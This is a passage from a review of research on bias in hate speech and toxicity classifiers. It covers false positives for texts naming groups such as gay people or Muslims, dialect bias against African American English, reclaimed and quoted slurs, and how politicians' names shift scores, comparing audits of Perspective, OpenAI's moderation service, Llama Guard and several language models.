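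One of the paper's figures for Claude also looks wrong. Proebsting and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 60% on comments and posts, so the ratio of 1.97 for texts about white people would imply a rate of 118%.

#### Groups compared after adjusting for other differences

Proebsting and colleagues also fitted a regression for each system to estimate each group's effect while holding constant the other groups mentioned, text length, the type of collection, and whether a slur or slang term had linked the text to a group. For the three systems that return flags, the coefficients convert into the following multipliers for the odds of a false positive. A value of 2 means the odds double.

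| Group mentioned | Claude | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Christians | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Men | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| White people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| LGBT people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Proebsting and colleagues name straight people and Christians as the two exceptions to a general pattern of suppression. Christians are only a partial exception, since texts about them had lower odds of a false positive with Claude and Llama Guard but higher odds with OpenAI, and got higher scores from Google. Texts about disabled people did slightly better than average with Llama Guard and OpenAI. Texts about non-Christian religions did worse than average on every system.

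White people had higher multipliers than non-white people on all three systems, which suggests that the subject of race affects flagging, as well as which race a text names. Comments that mention race are often arguments about it. Of 50 OpenAI false positives that the researchers read from the comments and posts, 42 concerned politics and 23 expressed bias against a group. Those 23 were hardly neutral mentions, and some readers would say OpenAI was right to flag them.

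The reasons for the flags differed by group. Texts about disabled people were more likely than other texts to be flagged for self-harm, texts about LGBT and straight people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. A single toxicity score would not show these differences.

#### The same systems on template sentences

Proebsting and colleagues report separate ratios for Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, where only the group changes. For OpenAI's flags, the ratio was 0.1 for non-Christian religions, the group with the worst result on comments and posts. The ratio was zero for six other groups, 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people.

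OpenAI had trained its model on similar template sentences. The model may have learned to ignore "Muslim" in "I am Muslim" while still reacting to the way people discuss Islam in real comments. If so, a good result on such templates is weak evidence of how the service treats ordinary posts.

Google's ratio was 2.16 for both Christians and non-Christian religions, which fits the explanation that its service was scoring religion as a topic. Proebsting and colleagues used the highest score from any category, and they note that Google's service flagged the longer texts about non-Christian religions for "Religion & Belief" and those about disabled people for "Health". Their ratios for Google therefore reflect both wrongful flagging of groups and correct recognition of topics.

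On the templates, Claude's highest ratio was 5.15, for white people, and Llama Guard's was 1.75, for non-white people. Three of the systems each had their highest ratio for a different group, although all were tested on the same sentences.

### Harmless texts about gay people

"Gay" is the clearest case of a group name that raises scores by itself. In Hartmann and colleagues' substitution test, it raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with its majority counterpart, which would move a harmless sentence from 0.5 past a threshold of 0.7. "LGBTQ+" raised the score by only 0.05. It is a newer label for many of the same people, but it hasn't been used as a playground insult to the same extent.

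The template results for OpenAI show the same pattern. About a fifth of the template sentences concern LGBT people, so a ratio of 3.59 means those sentences accounted for roughly 70% of the service's false positives on that set.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, appear to have found a much larger problem. Repeating an earlier test, they ran nine hate speech detectors, including Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's current moderation model, on texts that language models had written about 34 groups. All but one did badly on texts about gay people because they flagged so many harmless ones. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome".

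These counts do not fit the datasets that Becker and colleagues describe. The original dataset has about 7,800 texts, an average of 230 per group. Their new dataset has 314 texts about gay people, so Perspective cannot have flagged 595 different ones in it.

Becker and colleagues attribute the result to their thresholds, because the problem disappeared when they ran the same analysis on the earlier study's results. For each detector, they had chosen the threshold that gave the best F1 on the whole dataset. But they also report that Perspective's threshold stayed fairly close to the one used before. A small change could cause hundreds of new errors about a single group only if most of the harmless texts about that group scored between the two thresholds. The finding agrees in direction with the substitution tests, but the figure of 508 is too uncertain to estimate how often Perspective makes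 this mistake.

### Prompted language models

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested a wider range of groups than any of these audits. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the general language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each of their 1.3 million generated sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and some sentences added a call for hostility or violence. The groups were defined by race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, as well as by traits such as occupation, education and interests.

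The systems agreed most on statements about sexual orientation, race and gender. They disagreed more about groups defined by education, interests or class, and also varied widely on statements about Christians. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

Most of these sentences were hateful, so the systems disagree mainly about how much hate each one catches. A minority were neutral or positive, including some that used a slur to praise a group, such as "All [slur] are great people". Two of the seven systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service, treated slurs as harmful even in these positive sentences, whereas the others seemed to judge the sentence as a whole. This result does not show how the systems treat ordinary group names.

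#### Excess errors within a template

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* is the most recent and most tightly controlled of these tests. It used HateCheck's 421 shared templates, 96 of which are harmless. On September 24 and 25, 2026, it tested four language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

The measure compares a model's errors for one group with its errors for the other six on the same templates:

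excess error for group g = average over templates of [ e(g) − average of e(h) over the other six groups h ]

Here e is 1 if the model misclassifies the sentence about that group and 0 otherwise. Harmless templates give an excess false positive rate, and hateful templates give an excess false negative rate.

As an invented example, take four harmless templates and calculate the excess for Black people:

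| Template | Sentence about Black people | Other groups' sentences flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | flagged | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| B | flagged | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| C | not flagged | 1 of 6 | −0.17 |
| D | not flagged | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

The average is 0.33, an excess of 33 percentage points. Template B adds less to the average than template A because the model also flagged it when it named other groups. A template that the model flagged for all seven groups would add nothing, even if the flags were clearly wrong.

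This control reduced GLM's apparent bias against Black people. Across all harmless HateCheck cases, GLM flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the 96 shared templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), or three or four sentences.

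The gaps in missed hate did not disappear in the same way. The excess errors for women and immigrants, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Hate against women missed | Hate against immigrants missed | Harmless texts about women flagged | Harmless texts about immigrants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +4.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Hy4 | +8.3 | +2.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
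| MiniMax | +0.6 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +2.6 |

DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4 missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups, and the difference is statistically reliable. Hy4 missed 32 hateful cases about women, including "Women are just so sickening", but classified the same statement as hateful when it named another group. MiniMax's false positive gaps could be due to chance.

Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close Hy4's gap for women, and it widened the gap for immigrants. The definition listed national origin among the protected traits but did not mention immigration status. Hy4's excess for missed hate against immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of the new errors came with the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. A website that prompts a model with its own policy should therefore check which groups the policy leaves out.

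The small gaps in false positive rates between groups are a large improvement on older research models. Of the six BERT classifiers that Balkır and colleagues tested in 2022, five flagged 78% or more of HateCheck's neutral and positive statements about Muslims. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its sentences may be in the newer models' training data. An error can also be common even when its rate is similar across groups. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to object to it, with no clear difference between groups.

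Chinese companies developed all four models, so the results may not hold for the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The general-purpose Western models in Fasching and Lelkes's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, are from 2024 and several generations old.

### Why the audits disagree

Perspective is among the best systems in two of these audits and among the worst in another. In Proebsting and colleagues' study, OpenAI's service either treats religions almost equally or suppresses texts about non-Christian ones, depending on the collection of texts. Differences between systems explain only part of these conflicting results, since they occur even for the same service.

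The false positive rate depends heavily on the texts used to measure it. A real comment about Muslims may also mention terrorism, war or immigration, and any of these words can raise its score, whereas a template tests the name alone. The rate on real comments is the one that matters for a website, because it measures errors on the kind of text its users write. The template result is more useful to a developer deciding whether to retrain the model on the word "Muslim" or on discussions of Islam.

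Audits also differ in what they count as harmless text about a group. Hartmann and colleagues relied on annotators, while Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings for films and television. The reclaimed slurs among HateCheck's harmless cases accounted for most of GLM's apparent bias.

The same scores can make a service look good or bad, depending on the threshold for flagging a text. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. It ranked the texts much better than those error rates suggest, with an AUC of 0.83.

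Becker and colleagues chose thresholds on a dataset in which nearly half the texts were hateful. A low threshold works well there because many of the extra flags are correct. On a website where 3% of posts are hateful, the same threshold would mostly add false positives. The earlier study they repeated used a threshold of 0.356 for Perspective, about half the 0.7 common in other research. A harmless sentence about gay people that scores 0.5 would be a false positive at 0.356 but correctly left unflagged at 0.7.

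## Slurs, swear words and reclaimed terms

Slurs and swear words are stronger cues than the names of groups, and Zhou and colleagues found that they also cause more false positives. People swear about late buses, greet friends with reclaimed slurs and repeat insults to complain about them. Much hate speech, however, contains no slurs or swear words.

### Separating hate from rudeness

Davidson and colleagues built their 2017 dataset to find out whether a classifier could tell hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. They collected tweets by searching for terms from the Hatebase lexicon, some of which, such as "charlie" and "bird", hardly ever have a hateful meaning. At least three workers labeled each tweet, following instructions that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Only 5% of the tweets got the hate speech label from a majority of their labelers, and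 only 1.3% from all of them.

Some slurs did separate hate speech from offensive language. The n-word ending in "-er" and "f*ggot" were generally associated with hate speech, while "f*g" and "b*tch" appeared in both hateful and offensive tweets. The classifier gave its highest hate scores to tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs. This worked for the most blatant abuse, but the classifier also labelled some everyday talk between friends and the rap lyric "these h*es ain't loyal" as hateful.

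According to the workers' labels, only 44% of the tweets that the classifier labelled hateful were hateful. The share is this low because the offensive category is much larger than the hateful one. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) counts 1,430 hateful tweets in the dataset, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 others. At the error rates given earlier, the classifier found about 870 of the hateful tweets, but it also labelled about 960 offensive tweets and 80 others hateful.

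The hateful tweets the classifier missed mostly lacked the slurs it had learned to associate with hate. One missed tweet did contain a slur, in a demand to deport every "sl*nt" in Los Angeles and demolish Chinatown, but the word was a weak cue because anti-Chinese abuse was rare in the training data.

### Hate without slurs

A more recent audit, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), found both kinds of error in AutoMod, the moderation tool of the large streaming site Twitch. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent messages to closed channels and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked. At the strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had got through, AutoMod blocked all of them.

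AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. The researchers wrote these messages to test whether AutoMod uses context, so the figure is not an estimate of its false positive rate in ordinary chat. The 22% may be lower than the rate for everyday abuse, because one of the four datasets contains only texts written to fool classifiers.

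Newer classifiers based on language models miss less hate speech. Jin and colleagues tested several systems on sentences that GPT-3.5 had written to fit HateCheck's functional tests. On average across seven groups, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 92% of the hateful sentences, Perspective 78%, and an older RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets 56%.

### Bias against the people writing

Identity term bias concerns the people a text mentions. A classifier can also make more errors on texts by one group of writers, whatever they write about. Most research on this problem concerns African American English, a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use.

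Sap and colleagues give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday" in African American English. Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. A substitution test, which swaps the names of groups, can't detect this difference because neither sentence names a group. A service could therefore give the words "Black" and "white" the same score and still flag Black users more often.

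Sap and colleagues measured the problem in training data with a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In the Davidson tweets, the estimated probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the offensive label and −0.06 with the hate label. In the Founta tweets, it correlated at 0.36 with the abusive label and 0.14 with the hateful label.

They then trained a neural network on each collection and compared its false positive rates for tweets in African American English and in the English typical of white users:

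| Training data | Wrongly assigned label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The largest differences are in the labels for rude language. On these test tweets, a website that used the Davidson classifier to remove only hate speech would have treated African American English better than white-aligned English. All the rates depend on the original annotators' labels, so the real gap could be larger if the annotators mislabelled harmless tweets in African American English.

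The estimate of dialect is also imperfect, but the pattern held in tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race. The Davidson classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author was African American as when its author was white.

The n-word accounts for much of the correlation between African American English and the hateful label in the Founta data, but not for the correlation with the abusive label. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing the form ending in "-a" or its plural, the correlation with the hateful label fell from 0.14 to 0.05, while the correlation with the abusive label rose slightly, to 0.38.

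#### Telling annotators about the dialect

Part of the bias comes from annotators who judge a tweet without knowing who wrote it. Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

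| Information given | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions are statistically reliable except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But the instructions also told these workers that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the n-word ending in "-a" as an example. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of this advice. Some workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

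#### Comparing tweets that contain the same word

A classifier that treats every use of a frequently flagged word alike will still flag Black users more often if they write that word more often. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested how much this matters. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and ran each one on tweets by people whose language was strongly associated with either Black or white Americans. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a", and again using only those containing "b*tch".

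Each cell below gives the share of tweets that received the label, first for Black-aligned and then for white-aligned language:

| Classifier and label | All tweets | With the n-word ending in "-a" | With "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% / 6.1% | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
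| Founta, abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% / 4.8% | 14.7% / 10.0% | 96.3% / 94.4% |

Most of the gaps between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets shrink when the tweets being compared contain the same word, and some reverse. The clearest exception is the Founta classifier, which labelled Black-aligned tweets containing "b*tch" as hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets containing it.

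The Davidson and Founta classifiers almost always gave tweets containing either word one of the two negative labels, whoever wrote them. This affects Black-aligned tweets far more often, because the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of them and only 0.15% of white-aligned tweets.

The Davidson classifier labels 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech. Tweets containing the word make up about 1.3 percentage points of that (2.25% × 57.8%), compared with 0.1 points of the 1.9% for white-aligned tweets. The word therefore accounts for roughly 1.2 points, or 40%, of the three-point gap. Without those tweets, the rates would still be about 3.6% and 1.8%.

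The rest could come from other slurs and swear words, harmless features of the dialect, or real differences in how often the two groups of tweets are abusive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber cannot rule out real differences, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. They had expected more racist language in the white-aligned tweets, since white people often direct racism at African Americans.

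#### Later tests of dialect

The gap still exists in at least one widely used open classifier, toxic-bert, which was trained on Jigsaw's data. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15, and the average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and did not match them by topic or swearing, so some of the gap may be justified.

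The evidence for large language models is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score possible answers during a language model's training. The reward models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English, and were frequently higher for versions in white mainstream English. A language model trained with such scores could learn to treat the dialect as worse writing, but the study does not show that it would flag the dialect as hate speech.

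### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs involve both bias about the people mentioned and bias about the people writing, because each slur refers to a group whose members write most of its friendly uses. If a classifier treats the word as proof of hate, it silences the people it is supposed to protect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes how annotators with racist beliefs can cause both kinds of bias at once.

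Correct labels for reclaimed slurs are hard to obtain, even from members of the groups they target. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 each with the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and "b*tch". Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judged whether a moderation system should report the posts about their own group as hate speech. They judged each post twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

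Chance and colleagues compared each post's Perspective score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective's scores were therefore closer to how Black annotators would judge a post by someone who wasn't Black. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. For "b*tch", the average difference was 0.18 if the author was a woman and 0.22 if not, so the author's identity mattered much less.

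*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems on the same posts. Four were moderation models and four were general language models, including GPT-4o. Their agreement with the annotators' majority vote on whether a use was reclaimed or derogatory ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. On the n-word, no system scored above 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts, and most systems were right no more often.

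These results look worse for the models than they are, because the annotators hardly agreed about which uses were reclaimed. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.21 for "b*tch", 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. A different handful of annotators might have produced different majority votes, and no system can reliably match labels that are so unstable. The poor results on the n-word may therefore reflect problems with the labels as much as problems with the systems.

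These disagreements do not affect WildGuard's result. It flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them. But its developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, and the posts were not requests.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made Llama 3.1 worse. Chance and Chang also stated in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They interpret this as a general drop in scores rather than better judgement, although the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses.

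The general models in this audit date from 2024, but there is some evidence that newer ones have the same problem. Reclaimed slurs caused most of GLM's false positives about Black people in the HateCheck test of September 2026. Better training data will be hard to collect. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. Reclaimed uses in these tweets were much rarer than other uses and differed between languages.

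### Quoting a slur to object to it

In one tweet in the 2017 dataset, a user asked, "Why no boycott of racist 'redsk*ns'?", and called for the American football team to change its name. The user repeated the slur to condemn it, but the workers labelled the tweet as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed the tweet and reacted to the word. Their classifier labelled it as merely offensive, which was more accurate but counted as a missed case of hate speech.

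Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A person who calls someone a slur uses the word, while a person who writes "he called me a f*ggot" mentions it. A word-count model adds the same weight for the slur in both cases. To tell them apart, a classifier has to recognise that "called me" attributes the word to someone else. Online, people often leave out the quotation marks that would make this easier.

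Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested the distinction on pairs of hateful statements and replies by experts. One reply began, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The systems had to decide whether each text was hate speech:

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
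|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 did best on both kinds of error. Judging by the percentages, though, the test included only about 90 replies, so its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is uncertain. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether the hateful language was used or mentioned, it misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies. Across this test and a similar one on misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified in this way and 4.5% of the rest. The misclassification may have caused the extra flags, or some replies may have been harder to classify on both tasks.

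Quoted slurs may cause few false positives in ordinary conversations. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that replies opposing hate speech had high toxicity scores. Removing quoted text and replacing slurs hardly changed the average score, which suggests that most of the toxicity came from the repliers' own words. A reply can object to racism and still be rude, in which case a toxicity classifier should flag it.

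The angry tone of such a reply can lead a hate speech classifier to flag it by mistake. Jin and colleagues found that models often mistook negative emotions for hate, including sadness about hate speech and disapproval of it. Quotation still causes errors in some current language models, such as MiniMax.

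## Names of politicians, parties and political movements

Classifiers can learn to treat the names of politicians and parties as cues for hate speech, because people often get angry when they argue about politics and because researchers have used political words to search for angry posts. The names themselves are not insults, and an attack on a politician or party is not hate speech if the definition covers only traits such as race and religion.

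### Searching for offensive tweets with political words

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced OLID, a dataset of 14,100 English tweets. They collected half of the tweets with political keywords, which they expected to bring in more offensive language. Annotators labelled 33% of all the tweets offensive. The share varied by search, and the last column uses it to calculate the PMI between each search and the offensive label:

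| Search | Offensive tweets | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| "liberals" | 38.0% | 0.14 |
| "gun control" | 34.7% | 0.05 |
| replies to Breitbart News | 31.6% | −0.04 |
| "MAGA" | 27.7% | −0.17 |
| "antifa" | 26.7% | −0.21 |
| "conservatives" | 23.2% | −0.35 |
| tweets that Twitter's filter marked as unsafe | 58.9% | 0.58 |
| "he is" | 32.4% | −0.02 |
| "she is" | 26.6% | −0.21 |
| "you are" | 21.0% | −0.45 |

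A classifier trained on this data could learn to raise a tweet's score slightly for "liberals" and lower it for "conservatives" and "MAGA". The political associations are all weak compared with the PMI of 1.79 for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments. About 70% of the tweets from the political searches were harmless, so the classifier also gets many examples of ordinary political talk.

The associations depend on what else is in the training data. If a developer added 14,100 harmless tweets about other subjects, the overall share of offensive tweets would fall to 16.5%, and the PMI would rise to 0.52 for "MAGA" and 0.34 for "conservatives". Both words would become evidence of offensive language, even though the labels on the original tweets had not changed.

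The percentages do not show whom the offensive tweets insult. A tweet containing "liberals" could attack liberals, or it could come from a liberal swearing at someone else. The percentages are also for searches rather than individual words, since a tweet found by searching for "MAGA" may also contain "liberals".

OLID has a separate label for insults and threats aimed at a group, and it counts people who share a political affiliation as a group. Zampieri and colleagues note that many posts with this label match what people commonly call hate speech. A hate speech classifier trained on the label would therefore learn to count insults to Democrats or Republicans as hate.

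The choice of searches can also favour one side. In a trial with 300 tweets, only 8.3% of the replies to *The New Yorker*, which the researchers describe as left-wing, were offensive. They dropped that search and kept the one for replies to Breitbart News, which they describe as far-right. Both critics and supporters reply to news accounts, so a classifier could learn the vocabulary of either group from the remaining replies.

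Collecting similar numbers of hostile and harmless posts about each politician can weaken the link between a name and a label. Pandya, Jin and colleagues did this for 18 members of the British parliament in *Hostility Detection in UK Politics* (2024). For each member, they picked five busy days between November 2020 and December 2022, and from each day took 17 tweets that an existing classifier rated hostile and 20 that it did not. Annotators then relabelled the tweets and found 44% of them hostile.

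Party words were still associated with the hostile label. The Conservatives, who were then in government, received the most hostility, and words associated with the party's name included "scum" and "johnsonout". Labour has governed since July 2024, so a classifier trained on these tweets may treat "Tory" as a sign of hostility when much of the anger has moved to another party. About three quarters of the hostile tweets did not target race, gender or religion, so the dataset is better suited for detecting abuse of politicians than for detecting hate speech.

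### Names in attacks on individuals

*Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) compared the named entities that a program found in three sets of tweets. People made up 55.8% of the entities in hate speech directed at an individual, 42.1% in hate speech about a whole group, and 46.4% in a random sample. A person's name is therefore weaker evidence of hate against groups than of personal attacks.

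"Trump" and "Hillary" were prominent in all three sets, most of which came from tweets posted between January 2016 and July 2017, around a US presidential election. Ordinary names such as Scott and Katie were more typical of directed hate, partly because ElSherief and colleagues required most of the tweets in that set to contain a term from Hatebase, mention another Twitter account and include a word such as "you".

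Those tweets also had to score highly on two of Perspective's models. If Perspective gave higher scores to tweets that named certain people, the selection would have favoured those names. The percentages are shares of all named entities, not of tweets, so they cannot show how likely a tweet that mentions Trump is to be hateful.

A hateful tweet can name a politician without targeting them. In one tweet in the collection, a user told another that Obama and Hillary would not protect them once Trump was president, then called the other user an anti-lesbian slur. The slur justifies the tweet's label, but a classifier trained on the tweet also receives the three politicians' names as examples of words in hate speech.

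### Replacing pronouns with famous names

A substitution test can measure whether a classifier has learned associations with particular names. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell tested a toxicity model and a sentiment model by replacing pronouns with the names of controversial public figures, chosen by how often their Wikipedia pages were edited.

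The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90. The same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's, and 0.69 with Rihanna's. At a threshold of 0.7, the model would flag the sentence with every name except Rihanna's.

For the main test, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: replies to politicians on Facebook, replies to other public figures on Facebook, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". Because they started from pronouns, the researchers avoided selecting sentences that already suited particular names.

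Three of their measures use scores. Here x is the original comment, xₙ is the same comment with name n in place of the pronoun, and f is the model's score:

ScoreSens(n) = average over comments of [ f(xₙ) − f(x) ]

ScoreDev = average over comments of [ standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names ]

ScoreRange = average over comments of [ highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ) ]

ScoreSens shows whether a particular name tends to raise or lower scores. The other two measures, standard deviation and range, show how much a comment's scores vary across the whole list of names. In the "I hate" example, the standard deviation is about 0.08 and the range is 0.21.

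On the real comments, the toxicity model's ScoreRange was between 0.103 and 0.118, and its ScoreDev was between 0.022 and 0.025. A typical comment's score could therefore change by about 0.10 depending on the name it contained, but most names gave similar scores. ScoreRange uses only the two most extreme names and tends to grow with the number of names, so it is not comparable across lists of different lengths.

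In Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average compared with the pronoun, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians' and actors' names tended to raise it more than musicians' and athletes' names did. These averages are much smaller than the 0.24 that Hartmann and colleagues measured for "gay", although the two tests used different models and comparisons.

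Names changed the scores more in comments with low original scores. The correlation between a comment's original score and the size of the change was −0.48. Harmless comments usually have lower scores, so names tend to affect them more, but most are too far below the threshold for a change of 0.03 to cause a false positive. The test used no toxicity labels, so Prabhakaran and colleagues could not count how many of the changed flags were errors.

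#### What a label distance means

A fourth measure, LabelDist, compares the flags instead of the scores:

LabelDist = average over names of [ 1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ| ]

A is the set of comments flagged with the original pronoun, and Bₙ is the set flagged with name n. The fraction divides the number of comments flagged both times by the number flagged at least once. Subtracting it from 1 gives the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no comments.

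Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 comments with the pronoun and 52 with a politician's name, and 40 comments are flagged both times. The model has flagged 62 different comments, so the distance is 1 − 40/62, or 0.35. The result changed for only 22 comments, or 2.2% of the 1,000. Of the 50 comments originally flagged, 10 (20%) lost their flags.

The label distances for the toxicity model ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Each distance is the number of changed decisions divided by the number of comments flagged before or after the name swap, not by the number of all comments. At high thresholds the model flags few comments, so a couple of changes can produce a large distance. If a model flags four comments before the swap and four after, with three in common, the decision changed for two of five comments and the distance is 0.40.

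#### When a name should change the score

Perturbation sensitivity analysis assumes that a sentence's score should not depend on who it names. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong, because "he is like Hitler" should not get the same sentiment score as "he is like Gandhi", but argue that trends across many comments still indicate a bias. Their argument is reasonable for sentences such as "I saw him on television", where any name fits, but less so for comparisons.

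Political names make hate speech harder to classify because their meaning depends on the speaker. "You sound like Trump" can be praise or an insult, depending on who says it. A classifier that gives it a high score may have learned how most people in its training data use the comparison. Swapping in another politician's name will not show whether the score is right for this speaker.

Research on newer language models has also tested politicians' names, but in sentiment classification rather than hate speech detection. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), by Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, cites evidence that the way models classify sentiment varies with politically salient targets. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) included sentences about Angela Merkel, Mariano Rajoy and Marine Le Pen. It also tested fictional names, but these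 were hard to make neutral, partly because names that sounded non-Western introduced a slight negative bias. A model can classify a sentence as negative about Le Pen without flagging it as hate speech, so these results do not give a false positive rate for hate speech.

### Training on one side's harmless posts

The political content of the harmless examples can affect which names become cues. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, started with 15,567 German tweets, of which 5,147 were offensive. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced the harmless ones with tweets from a radical left-wing network, a radical right-wing network or a politically neutral sample. They matched the new tweets to the originals by topic and labelled every new tweet harmless.

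One of the test tweets argued that Merkel, then chancellor, would have been out of office long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. The tweet was harmless, but the classifier trained on left-wing tweets scored it 0.96, compared with 0.35 for the neutral classifier and 0.10 for the right-wing one. The SHAP value of "Merkel" was 0.31 for the left-wing classifier, 0.16 for the neutral one and 0.04 for the right-wing one.

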